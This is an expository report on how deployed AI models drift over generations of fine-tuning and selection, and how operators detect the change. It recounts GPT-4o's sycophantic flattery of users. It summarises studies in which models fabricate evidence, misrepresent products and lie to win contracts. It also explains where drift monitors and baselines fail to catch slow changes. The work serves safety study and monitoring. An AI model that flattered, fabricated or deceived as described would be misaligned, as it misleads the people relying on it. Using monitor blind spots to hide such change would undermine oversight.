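| 0 | 2.0 points too few refusals | 2.0 points too few |
| 1 | 1.0 too few | 2.0 too few |
| 2 | 0.5 too few | 2.0 too few |
| 3 | 0.25 too few | 1.0 too few |
| 4 | 0.13 too few | 0 |
| 5 | 0.06 too few | 1.0 too many |
| 6 | 0.03 too few | 1.5 too many |
| 7 | 0.02 too few | 1.5 too many |

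In generation 4 the model is exactly on target, but the makers see the 2-point error from generation 2 and raise refusals by another point. The error then swings back and forth, by less each time. If they corrected more than about 62% of the measured error per generation, the swings would grow. If they corrected less than about 15%, the error would not overshoot, but it would last much longer. Makers who know how old their measurements are can avoid the problem by subtracting the corrections they have made since then from the measured error.

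### OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025

Companies have published dated accounts of faults in models they serve, so some real delays in correction are known. The two best documented cases from 2025 are an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o and a set of faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. Neither involved a population of fine-tuned variants, and correction was easier than with published weights because each company could change its own models for all its users.

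OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Staff monitored early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

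Detection therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout, and full correction took about two more. That is fast, but many people were exposed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the fault.

Before the launch, some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, and those users seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched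 the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

These signals were weak in different ways. User approval strongly affected which version survived but correlated poorly with the norm against sycophancy. The testers' unease matched the norm better but had too little influence on the decision. In the terms of the selection example, the company gave most weight to a score with a low, possibly negative ρ.

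The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company's A/B tests measure, among other things. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a test that includes those ratings, whether or not its advice is good. The company believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

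Some of the evidence about GPT-4o's sycophancy could only have come later, because a user can rate flattering advice within seconds but may need weeks to find out that it was bad. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

### Anthropic's serving faults, August and September 2025

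Anthropic's faults took longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three errors in the software and hardware that run its Claude models. The errors made the answers worse, although the models had not changed. The dates in the table come from that account, but the length of the Opus 4.1 fault comes from a company notice quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

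| Fault | Model | Began | Ended | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 | 25 August | 28 August | 56.5 hours |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| Wrong choice of words | Haiku 3.5 | 25 August | 4 September | 10 days |
| Wrong choice of words | Opus 3 | 25 August | 12 September | 18 days |

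The first fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Some users were affected more than others because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The fix of 4 September reached Google's cloud platform by 16 September and Amazon's later.

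Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) write in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that the faults went undetected for weeks. Users had begun to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can barely change an overall average. Suppose 5% of answers are normally poor, and the wrong server doubles that to 10%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall rate rises to 5.04%. An operator who grades 10,000 answers a day would probably miss that rise, because the daily rate varies by about 0.2 points by chance. If 16% of requests go to the wrong server, the rate reaches 5.8%, which the same operator would probably notice within a day.

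Other things besides the small numbers made the faults hard to find. The company's evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited when engineers could look at conversations that users had not reported. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. When negative reports spiked on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine.

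An earlier correction had also hidden one of the faults. In December 2024 engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper error in the operation that quickly finds the most probable words. The error appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the fault had reached Opus 3 only on 12 September.

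Anthropic has since developed evaluations that can better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Continuous evaluation matters because a test before release cannot reveal a fault caused by a later change in traffic.

### Two accounts from 2026

Some of the same difficulties returned in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the models. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and reversed this 34 days later. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, making the model forgetful, and fixed the bug 15 days later. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, and removed it four days later.

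The reasons for the delays differed. The company knew from internal tests that less reasoning made the model slightly less capable, but many users disliked that trade-off. The memory bug affected only sessions idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding and confirming its cause took more than a week. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop on one test. The company had added that instruction as a correction, because its new model, Opus 4.7, was too wordy.

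Published accounts like these probably understate typical delays. A company can describe only the faults it has found, and faults that attract many complaints are likely to be found sooner.

Of these cases, the closest to drift along a lineage is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why successive versions of its models mentioned goblins and similar creatures increasingly often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, and of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI had measured the change early but did not find it especially alarming.

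A larger increase with GPT-5.4 a few months later prompted another analysis, this time comparing groups of users. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so goblins were nearly 80 times as frequent there as in other responses. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward for training that personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions. Reusing a model's own answers as training examples can strengthen such a habit further, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that contained the two words.

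OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions in Codex, its programming tool, but this did not change the model's weights. The time between first measuring the fault and finding its cause was therefore long enough for a later model to acquire it, even though one company made all the models and held all the records.

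## Drift when selection rewards the wrong behaviour

Using a score that favours variants which break a norm is worse than using no score. Such a score has a negative ρ in the plant breeders' formula, so stricter selection makes the drift faster. User approval may have had a negative ρ before OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The table continues the previous section's example of 0.2 points of drift per generation, but with ρ at −0.3.

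| Share dropped per generation | Added by fine-tuning | Added by selection | Total rise per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 points | 0 | 0.20 points |
| 20% | 0.2 points | 0.11 points | 0.31 points |
| 50% | 0.2 points | 0.24 points | 0.44 points |
| 80% | 0.2 points | 0.42 points | 0.62 points |

When maintainers keep only the top-scoring fifth of variants, the mean rises three times as fast as when they keep them all. They might not notice the cause, because a correlation of −0.3 among twenty variants is usually not statistically significant.

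### Beliefs that pass the test and do harm

A test score that correlates positively with true value can still favour bad behaviour that the test misses. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models that each hold a fixed number of "beliefs". Each belief has a test score, which Eicher calls its alignment signal, and a true value, which is its actual effect on the world. The correlation between the two is ρ. A belief counts as deceptive if its test score is positive and its true value is negative.

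If both numbers follow bell curves centred on zero, the starting share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Eicher builds the two numbers from two independent random ones, which scatter evenly in every direction around zero. The deceptive beliefs fill a wedge with an angle of 90° minus arcsin(ρ), and their share is that angle divided by 360°. The share is a quarter when ρ is 0 (a 90° wedge), a sixth when ρ is 0.5 (a 60° wedge), and still about a tenth when ρ is 0.8.

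A model's score F is an average over the beliefs that the test questions activate. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. A model that scores 0.2 higher than another has, on average, 1.2 times as many children when β is 1 and about 20 times as many when β is 15.

In the simplest version, children are exact copies of their parents. Eicher ran 50 simulations at each setting. As ρ rose from 0 to 1, the final true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40 and the final deceptive share fell from 35% to zero. The final test score stayed at about 0.4 throughout, so it did not distinguish harmful populations from harmless ones. Changing β mainly affected how fast the population settled, which happened almost at once when β was 15. Across the β settings, the final true value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 and the deceptive share between 19% and 21%.

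At ρ = 0, the deceptive share rose from 25% to 35%, but the average true value hardly changed. Selection removed beliefs that failed the test, whether they were harmful or beneficial, so a larger share of the remaining harmful beliefs passed it. The test therefore detected less of the harm, even though the population did about as much harm as before.

β matters so little here because nothing new enters the population. A population of copies can never do better on the test than its best founder, and stronger selection only gets it there sooner. Fine-tuning keeps producing new variation, as in the table above, so strong selection can keep moving the population. When Eicher added mutation, which replaces some of a child's beliefs with random ones, the final test score at β = 15 rose from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not improve. It was −0.058 at β = 1 and −0.083 at β = 15, a difference that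 could easily be chance if these runs varied as much as the earlier ones.

### How far a small deceptive cluster spreads

The mutation runs drew their beliefs from three clusters instead of a single bell curve.

| Cluster | Average test score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deceptive | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Without mutation, the final deceptive share was 32% when the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of all beliefs, and 55% when it supplied half. The average true value ended at about zero when the cluster supplied 30%.

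The 10% and 32% figures measure different things, so they don't show a tripling. The 10% is the weight of one cluster, while the 32% is the share of all beliefs with a positive test score and a negative true value, including many from the neutral cluster. If the other two clusters have equal weights, and test score and true value are independent within each cluster with standard deviations anywhere from 0.2 to 1, then 22% to 26% of beliefs already meet that definition at the start. The true rise would be only about 6 to 10 percentage points.

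The positions of the clusters also determine much of the result. The simulation gives benign and deceptive beliefs the same average test score, so selection can remove neutral beliefs but cannot separate benign beliefs from deceptive ones. Real deception may score higher than honesty because it fools evaluators, or lower because evaluators sometimes catch it.

Eicher then tried several changes to the tests. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value by 0.060, perhaps because the new questions disrupted the population before it could adapt. Gradually raising the correlation between test score and true value, to represent better evaluators, cut the deceptive share by 4.4 points but also lowered the test score by 0.101. Eicher treats the lower score as a cost, but part of the drop may come from harmful beliefs whose scores had been too high.

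Only the combination of better evaluators, changing tests and mutation improved true value (by 0.122) and cut deception (by 8.7 points) without significantly lowering the test score (−0.006, p = 0.55). Eicher's conclusion nevertheless lists the test score among the improvements. Eicher did not test the three changes in pairs, so two of them might have been enough. The simulation also assumes that evaluators improve, which is the hard part in practice.

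The simulation's other assumptions are just as strong: beliefs act independently, their effects add up, and all evaluators apply the same standard. It also assumes that mutations are random, whereas the fine-tuning experiments in earlier sections found changes with a consistent direction. None of its parameters comes from measurements of real models, so it cannot give a drift rate per generation for real variants, let alone per month.

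### When deception adds to reproductive success

In Harris's model of AI systems that design their successors, programs form an infinite tree, and each program has fixed probabilities of producing particular successors. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. Average fitness can fall, for example if each program produces one successor slightly worse than itself.

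Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and only ever copies itself. Suppose the limit is 2 and η is 0.1. A locked line with a fitness of 1.95 multiplies by 1.95 in every generation. At least a tenth of the unlocked programs' offspring are locked, so the unlocked group multiplies by at most 1.8. After 50 generations, the locked line has grown about 55 times as much as the unlocked group. Published weights resemble locked copies because anyone can keep copying an old file exactly.

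Harris then treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving evaluators. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 1, the highest total is 11. A population whose average approaches 11 must be close to the maximum on both, because extra capability cannot make up for missing deception. Under the same two conditions, selection therefore favours both, however small the reward for deception.

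Drift is faster when the reward for deception is larger. Suppose two locked lines have equal capability, worth 10, and one also earns 1 from deception. The deceptive line's growth factor is then 10% higher, so its size relative to the honest line doubles about every 7 generations. If deception earns only 0.1, doubling takes about 70 generations. These rates are derived for an idealised case, and Harris's theorem doesn't give a number of generations.

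The result depends on the two parts being independent. If deceptive systems were worse at designing capable successors, or if evaluators stopped any line of programs they caught deceiving them, an honest program might have the highest total. Harris also leaves out how AI systems communicate with each other and how people change their behaviour in response to the systems.

### Models trained to win over an audience

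Harris assumes that deception brings an advantage, and experiments on language models can test this. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win over simulated audiences. Each model wrote competing sales pitches for each of 1,024 products. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between the pitches, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the one that most customers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated the experiment with election statements and with social media posts about news stories. They instructed the model to stay faithful to its source.

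Each trained model then competed against its original version on 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked the texts for several harms. The table gives results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the contests. "Invented figures" are numbers that do not appear in the source. El and Zou call these disinformation.

| Task | Model | Gain | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
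| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

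Some of the individual harms were small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80.

Two of the three comparisons in the paper's abstract combine figures from different trained models. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing come from different training methods, and the Llama model with the 6.3% gain had only 5.7% more misrepresentation. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, but the accompanying increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric come from Qwen. The social media figures all describe one model, which gained 7.5% in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

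Large percentage increases can also rest on few cases. The 188.6% increase is a rise from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024, which is too large to be chance. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation, from about 9 pitches to 13, could well be chance. Across both models, both methods and all five harms, the rate of harm rose in 18 of 20 comparisons. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers defined by traits such as age and income instead of biographies, it rose in 13 of 20. In that repeat, misrepresentation and populism rose every time, while encouragement of unsafe behaviour mostly fell.

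The gains in persuasion carry over to people. In 925 choices between pitches from the trained and original models, human participants preferred the trained model's 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. Whether competition caused the harms is less certain. With the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% although its sales barely improved. Earlier sections showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, and El and Zou compared their trained models only with the original models. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen pitches would have separated the effect of selection from that of fine-tuning.

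The experiment ran for one round, so it measured the change over one generation but not whether a second round would add as much. With the simpler method, one pass through 1,024 examples in batches of 16 takes about 64 steps. Over those steps, Qwen's rate of invented figures on social media rose by 2.3 points, an average of 0.036 points per step.

### Fabrication during reinforcement learning

Testing a model at several points during training gives better evidence of how fast it drifts. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in cases based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Another model played a juror and stated its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor was rewarded only for increasing that probability, apart from a small bonus for correct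 formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judge model could count the claims the prosecutor made up.

With a stubborn juror, fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six over 100 training steps, an average increase of roughly 0.05 per case per step. This rate was measured within one run. The model's fabrications also increased in two unrelated tasks. By the end, 73% of cases with a neutral juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with nearly 100% with the stubborn juror.

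Wei and colleagues also measured how strongly each persuasion strategy was associated with the juror's final belief, which determines the strategies that selection favours. They collected 8,800 arguments and adjusted for the case and the experimental set-up. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure on the juror to change belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with success, though logical appeals also worked. The reward therefore favoured effective strategies whether or not they were honest.

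Some of the fabrications were errors rather than lies. When the models were asked whether claims they had invented were true, they accepted some of them, and later checkpoints were worse at recognising the same claims as false. Selection can therefore spread false statements even when the model that makes them does not identify them as false.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Behaviour can also change between rounds while the weights stay the same. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) sets up a bidding arena in which two AI agents compete for a client's contract. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client needs a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder meets the budget but needs 21 days, and the other meets the deadline but charges $6,500. The client sees only what the bidders say. An auditor that knows the bidders' real abilities counts their false claims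 but does not influence the result.

After a five-turn session, the agent reflects on what happened and rewrites its own strategy instructions. The table averages results across six models that had no explicit permission to deceive.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns with at least one false claim | 48% | 63% |
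| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Deception increased on every measure, but it was already very high before selection began. The agents lied in most sessions even then, because the scenarios gave neither bidder an honest way to meet all the client's terms. The experiment is therefore better evidence that competition increased the frequency of existing deception than that it made honest agents deceptive.

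The starting figures are also inconsistent. They match the paper's results for auctions in which each agent makes a single proposal. With one turn per session, the share of turns containing a false claim should equal the share of sessions containing one, but the averages are 48% of turns and 88% of sessions. If the later figures come from longer sessions, the auction format may explain part of the change, rather than the new strategy.

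Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means that a population using it can resist a few newcomers who behave differently. They did not test this, because they allowed only one strategy update. For the same reason, their result does not show whether the change they measured would continue at the same rate, level off or reverse.

Their most relevant evidence about longer evolution comes from testing strategies developed in one scenario in nine others. Those developed with encouragement to deceive won every contract for Gemini and Qwen, while Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67%. A lie about price or delivery time can work in almost any scenario, whereas an honest pitch depends on what the bidder can really offer. But the client in the arena never finds out that a deadline was false. Real clients eventually would, which might make deceptive strategies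 less successful over many rounds.

### Whether better evaluation can reverse the direction

If a poor score causes the drift, a better score should reverse it. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgment. A system would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators. Harris accepts that the system could still exploit flaws in the task.

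The selection criterion has to measure whether the model kept the norm, which is often harder than measuring whether it succeeded. An objective count, such as the number of sales, is not always a good guide to honesty, because a false product description can increase sales. Replacing people with software does not by itself make a criterion objective either. The audiences in the three experiments above were all language models, and training or reflection still produced more deceptive behaviour in most cases.

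However, commercial pressure does not always increase lying. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives customer-service agents a business reason to deny customers what the company owes them. Before scoring a conversation, the benchmark checks that the model knows what the customer is entitled to, so that ignorance does not count as lying. Fine-tuning for honesty significantly lowered the rate of deception, and none of the rewards aligned with the company's interests raised it by more than chance variation. This is evidence against assuming that every commercial reward has a negative ρ.

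Penalties for dishonest methods can also help. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies, a small amount of training on honest examples, and a lower reward for misaligned strategies. Making the model better at detecting fabrications did not reliably make it more honest, since a model that can recognise a false claim may still be rewarded for making it.

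The penalty needed to deter false claims depends on how often the auditor catches them. Suppose a false claim raises a bidder's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the auditor catches one false claim in five. The penalty must then exceed 25 points to make honesty the better strategy. A penalty of 30 points would be enough on average, but not for every kind of false claim. If the auditor catches 80% of claims that contradict a written record and 5% of vague exaggerations, the expected penalties are 24 points and 1.5 points, so selection would favour honesty about the record but still reward exaggeration.

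## How many observations it takes to detect a change in one variant

Penalties, retraining and withdrawal all have to wait until someone notices that a variant has changed. An operator who raises the alarm on weaker evidence catches real changes sooner, but also spends more time investigating variants that have not changed. Accepting weaker evidence shortens both the detection delay, counted here in graded outputs, and the average run length, which is the mean number of outputs between false alarms.

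### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

The oldest rule comes from factory quality control in the 1920s and raises an alarm when the latest measurement falls outside fixed limits. It ignores all earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect a small change. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from successive measurements. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, write it as

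Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ)/p₀(xₙ))), starting from W₀ = 0.

Here xₙ is the grade of the nth output, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of that grade before and after the change. The logarithm is positive if the grade is more likely after the change and negative if it is less likely. Because the sum W never falls below zero, a long run of good behaviour doesn't delay the detection of a later fault. The operator raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

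In the running example, 1% of a normal variant's outputs are violations, compared with 3% of a drifted variant's. Each violation therefore adds ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10, to the sum, and each clean output adds ln(0.97/0.99), or about -0.02. If the first three violations come at outputs 20, 60 and 80, the sum stays at zero until output 20, when it jumps to 1.10. It falls to 0.30 by output 59, rises to 1.40 at output 60 and reaches 2.11 at output 80.

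About 54 clean outputs cancel one violation, so the sum tends to fall when the violation rate is below about 1.8% and rise when it is above. A CUSUM designed to detect a rate of 3% will seldom raise an alarm when the rate rises to 1.5%, which suits an operator who tolerates rates up to 2%.

### From the threshold to the delay

After the change, each output adds on average

0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0132.

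This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much evidence one output gives that the change has happened. The sum takes about b/0.0132 outputs to reach a threshold of b.

The threshold depends on how rare false alarms should be. When nothing has changed, the evidence starting from any given output has at most a probability of e^(−b) of ever reaching b. Halme and Koivunen give the corresponding guarantee, that the average run length is at least e^b. For at most one false alarm per 100,000 outputs, b can therefore be ln(100,000), or about 11.5, and the delay is approximately

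ln(average run length) / divergence = 11.5/0.0132 ≈ 875 graded outputs.

An operator who grades ten outputs of this variant a day would need almost three months to detect the change, while one who grades 10,000 a day would need about two hours. The table applies the same formula to other changes from a normal rate of 1%.

| New violation rate | One false alarm per 10,000 outputs | Per 100,000 | Per 1,000,000 |
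|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,350 | 2,940 | 3,530 |
| 3% | 700 | 875 | 1,050 |
| 5% | 223 | 279 | 335 |
| 10% | 64 | 80 | 96 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the detection delay by only half, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the average number of outputs between false alarms. The size of the change matters much more. Detecting a rise to 2% takes over three times as many outputs as detecting a rise to 3%.

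The delay of 875 outputs is longer than necessary, because e^b is only a lower limit on the run length. In this example, a threshold of 11.5 would give about one false alarm in 16 million outputs. A threshold of about 6.5 is enough for one in 100,000, and shortens the average delay to about 450 outputs. This agrees with a more exact formula in Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, which subtracts a constant from ln(average run length) before dividing. The constant matters less as false alarms become rarer. If outputs are independent and both violation rates are known, no other method has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM with its threshold set to give exactly the chosen run length.

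### Fixed periodic tests

Many operators instead grade a batch of outputs at regular intervals and test each batch separately. Suppose a batch contains 1,000 outputs and the operator raises the alarm at 19 or more violations. A normal variant then causes about one false alarm per 150,000 outputs. If the violation rate rises to 3%, the first full batch after the change will almost certainly trigger the alarm, but the change usually happens partway through a batch, so the average delay is about 950 outputs. Batches of 300, with an alarm at nine violations, reduce the delay to about 600 outputs but cause slightly more false alarms. CUSUM's average delay is about 450 outputs because it doesn't discard evidence at the end of each batch.

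Repeating an ordinary significance test makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated on 30 independent daily batches, has a 79% chance of raising at least one. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that one common drift measure, the population stability index, raised alarms on nearly all 30 days when batches had fewer than 200 samples. For other detectors, stricter thresholds that accounted for the number of tests reduced false alarms but made real drift harder to detect.

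Testing after every new observation has the same effect. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a standard test that compares a rolling window of recent scores with the baseline after every new score. On two datasets, the test raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of the streams that had not changed. In the streams that did change, some of its apparent detections came before the change.

### When the change is gradual

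The 875-output estimate assumes that the violation rate jumps to 3% and stays there. If it rises slowly, the first outputs after the change provide almost no evidence. For a normally distributed measurement with variance σ², a shift of size δ gives δ²/(2σ²) of evidence per output. If the mean rises by c with each output, the shift after i outputs is ci, and the total evidence after n outputs is

c²/(2σ²) × (1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ c²n³/(6σ²).

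Liang and colleagues prove that, when false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible delay is approximately the time this total takes to reach ln(average run length). The delay is therefore about

n ≈ (6σ² ln(average run length)/c²)^(1/3).

At a violation rate of 1%, σ² is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. The table uses this value and a false alarm rate of one per 100,000 outputs.

| Rise per 100 outputs | Delay in outputs | Rise by the time of the alarm | Extra violations before the alarm |
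|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 410 | 4.1 points | 8 |
| 0.1 points | 1,900 | 1.9 points | 18 |
| 0.01 points | 8,800 | 0.9 points | 39 |

Slower drift raises the violation rate less but causes more extra violations before the alarm, because the evidence from each output is proportional to the square of the rise in the rate. If the rise is half as large, each output provides a quarter of the evidence, so the alarm takes about four times as many outputs and about twice as many extra violations occur before it.

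These figures are somewhat optimistic because the variance of a violation rate grows as the rate rises. Allowing for this lengthens the delays by 7% to 25%, with the largest increase for the fastest drift. The calculation also assumes the operator knows the slope. Liang and colleagues analyse a version of CUSUM that estimates unknown features of the change from a window of recent observations, and prove that it performs as well as a version that is given them, in the limit of very rare false alarms.

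Updating the baseline can hide slow drift. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) found that fixed baselines triggered alarms on legitimate learning, while baselines based on recent behaviour shifted along with a harmful change and triggered no alarm if the change was slow enough. An operator who compares this month's violation rate only with last month's can miss slow drift for the same reason.

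### Detecting any change in the model

Counting violations is slow partly because it records only whether each output is a violation, and violations are rare. Other features of the outputs may change sooner. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) compares two monitors in a simulation, each with 400 decisions per step and the same false alarm limit. Monitoring how often each type of decision occurred gave a median of 65 steps' warning before violations became observable, compared with 12 steps for counting only prohibited decisions. But the simulation was built so that harmless decisions changed first, and real drift may not follow that order.

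Tests of model identity check only whether a service is still running the same model with the same settings, and don't use the norm at all. Anyone who has the weights can compare the files directly, so these tests are mainly useful for models that people reach through an API, an interface that returns a model's answers but not its weights.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two collections of text, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service. The test counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). If answers from the same source match each other more than answers from different sources do, the sources probably differ. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power to detect changes such as lower numerical precision and hidden watermarks was 77.4%.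 It also detected a fine-tuned Llama model more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services as different from the Llama weights Meta had released.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar comparison to AI agents' choices of software tools. *DiFR* (2025) instead draws one answer per prompt from the service and about 100 from a trusted copy, then checks whether the service's tokens rank where they should among the trusted copy's probabilities.

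### One-token tests

Model equality testing needs whole passages of text, which becomes expensive if repeated every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by using token probabilities instead. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that the service returns for the most likely tokens. The log probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model is the same, so the test averages them over several requests in each of two groups and compares the averages. It then reshuffles the requests between the groups many times to find out how large a difference chance would produce.

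On a benchmark of small changes to five models, the test scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for model equality testing. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146. The test could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect because one LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. The benchmark used a very low learning rate, so ordinary LoRA variants should be easier to tell from their base models.

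The method works only where the service returns log probabilities. On the gateway OpenRouter, 23% of reachable endpoints (each being one model offered by one provider) returned them. In 2026 Chauvin and colleagues presented B3IT, which needs only the returned tokens. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice.

At low temperature, a small change in a model's weights can greatly shift its choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. If two candidate tokens' scores differ by Δ, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)), where T is the temperature. Suppose the scores are tied and a small change in the weights creates a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability moves from 50% to 50.2%, which would take a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it moves from 50% to 99.995%,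 so a few samples are enough. If one token had instead started with a lead of 1, narrowing the lead to 0.99 would have no visible effect at the low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any small change if there is a tie, and falls to zero if there is no tie.

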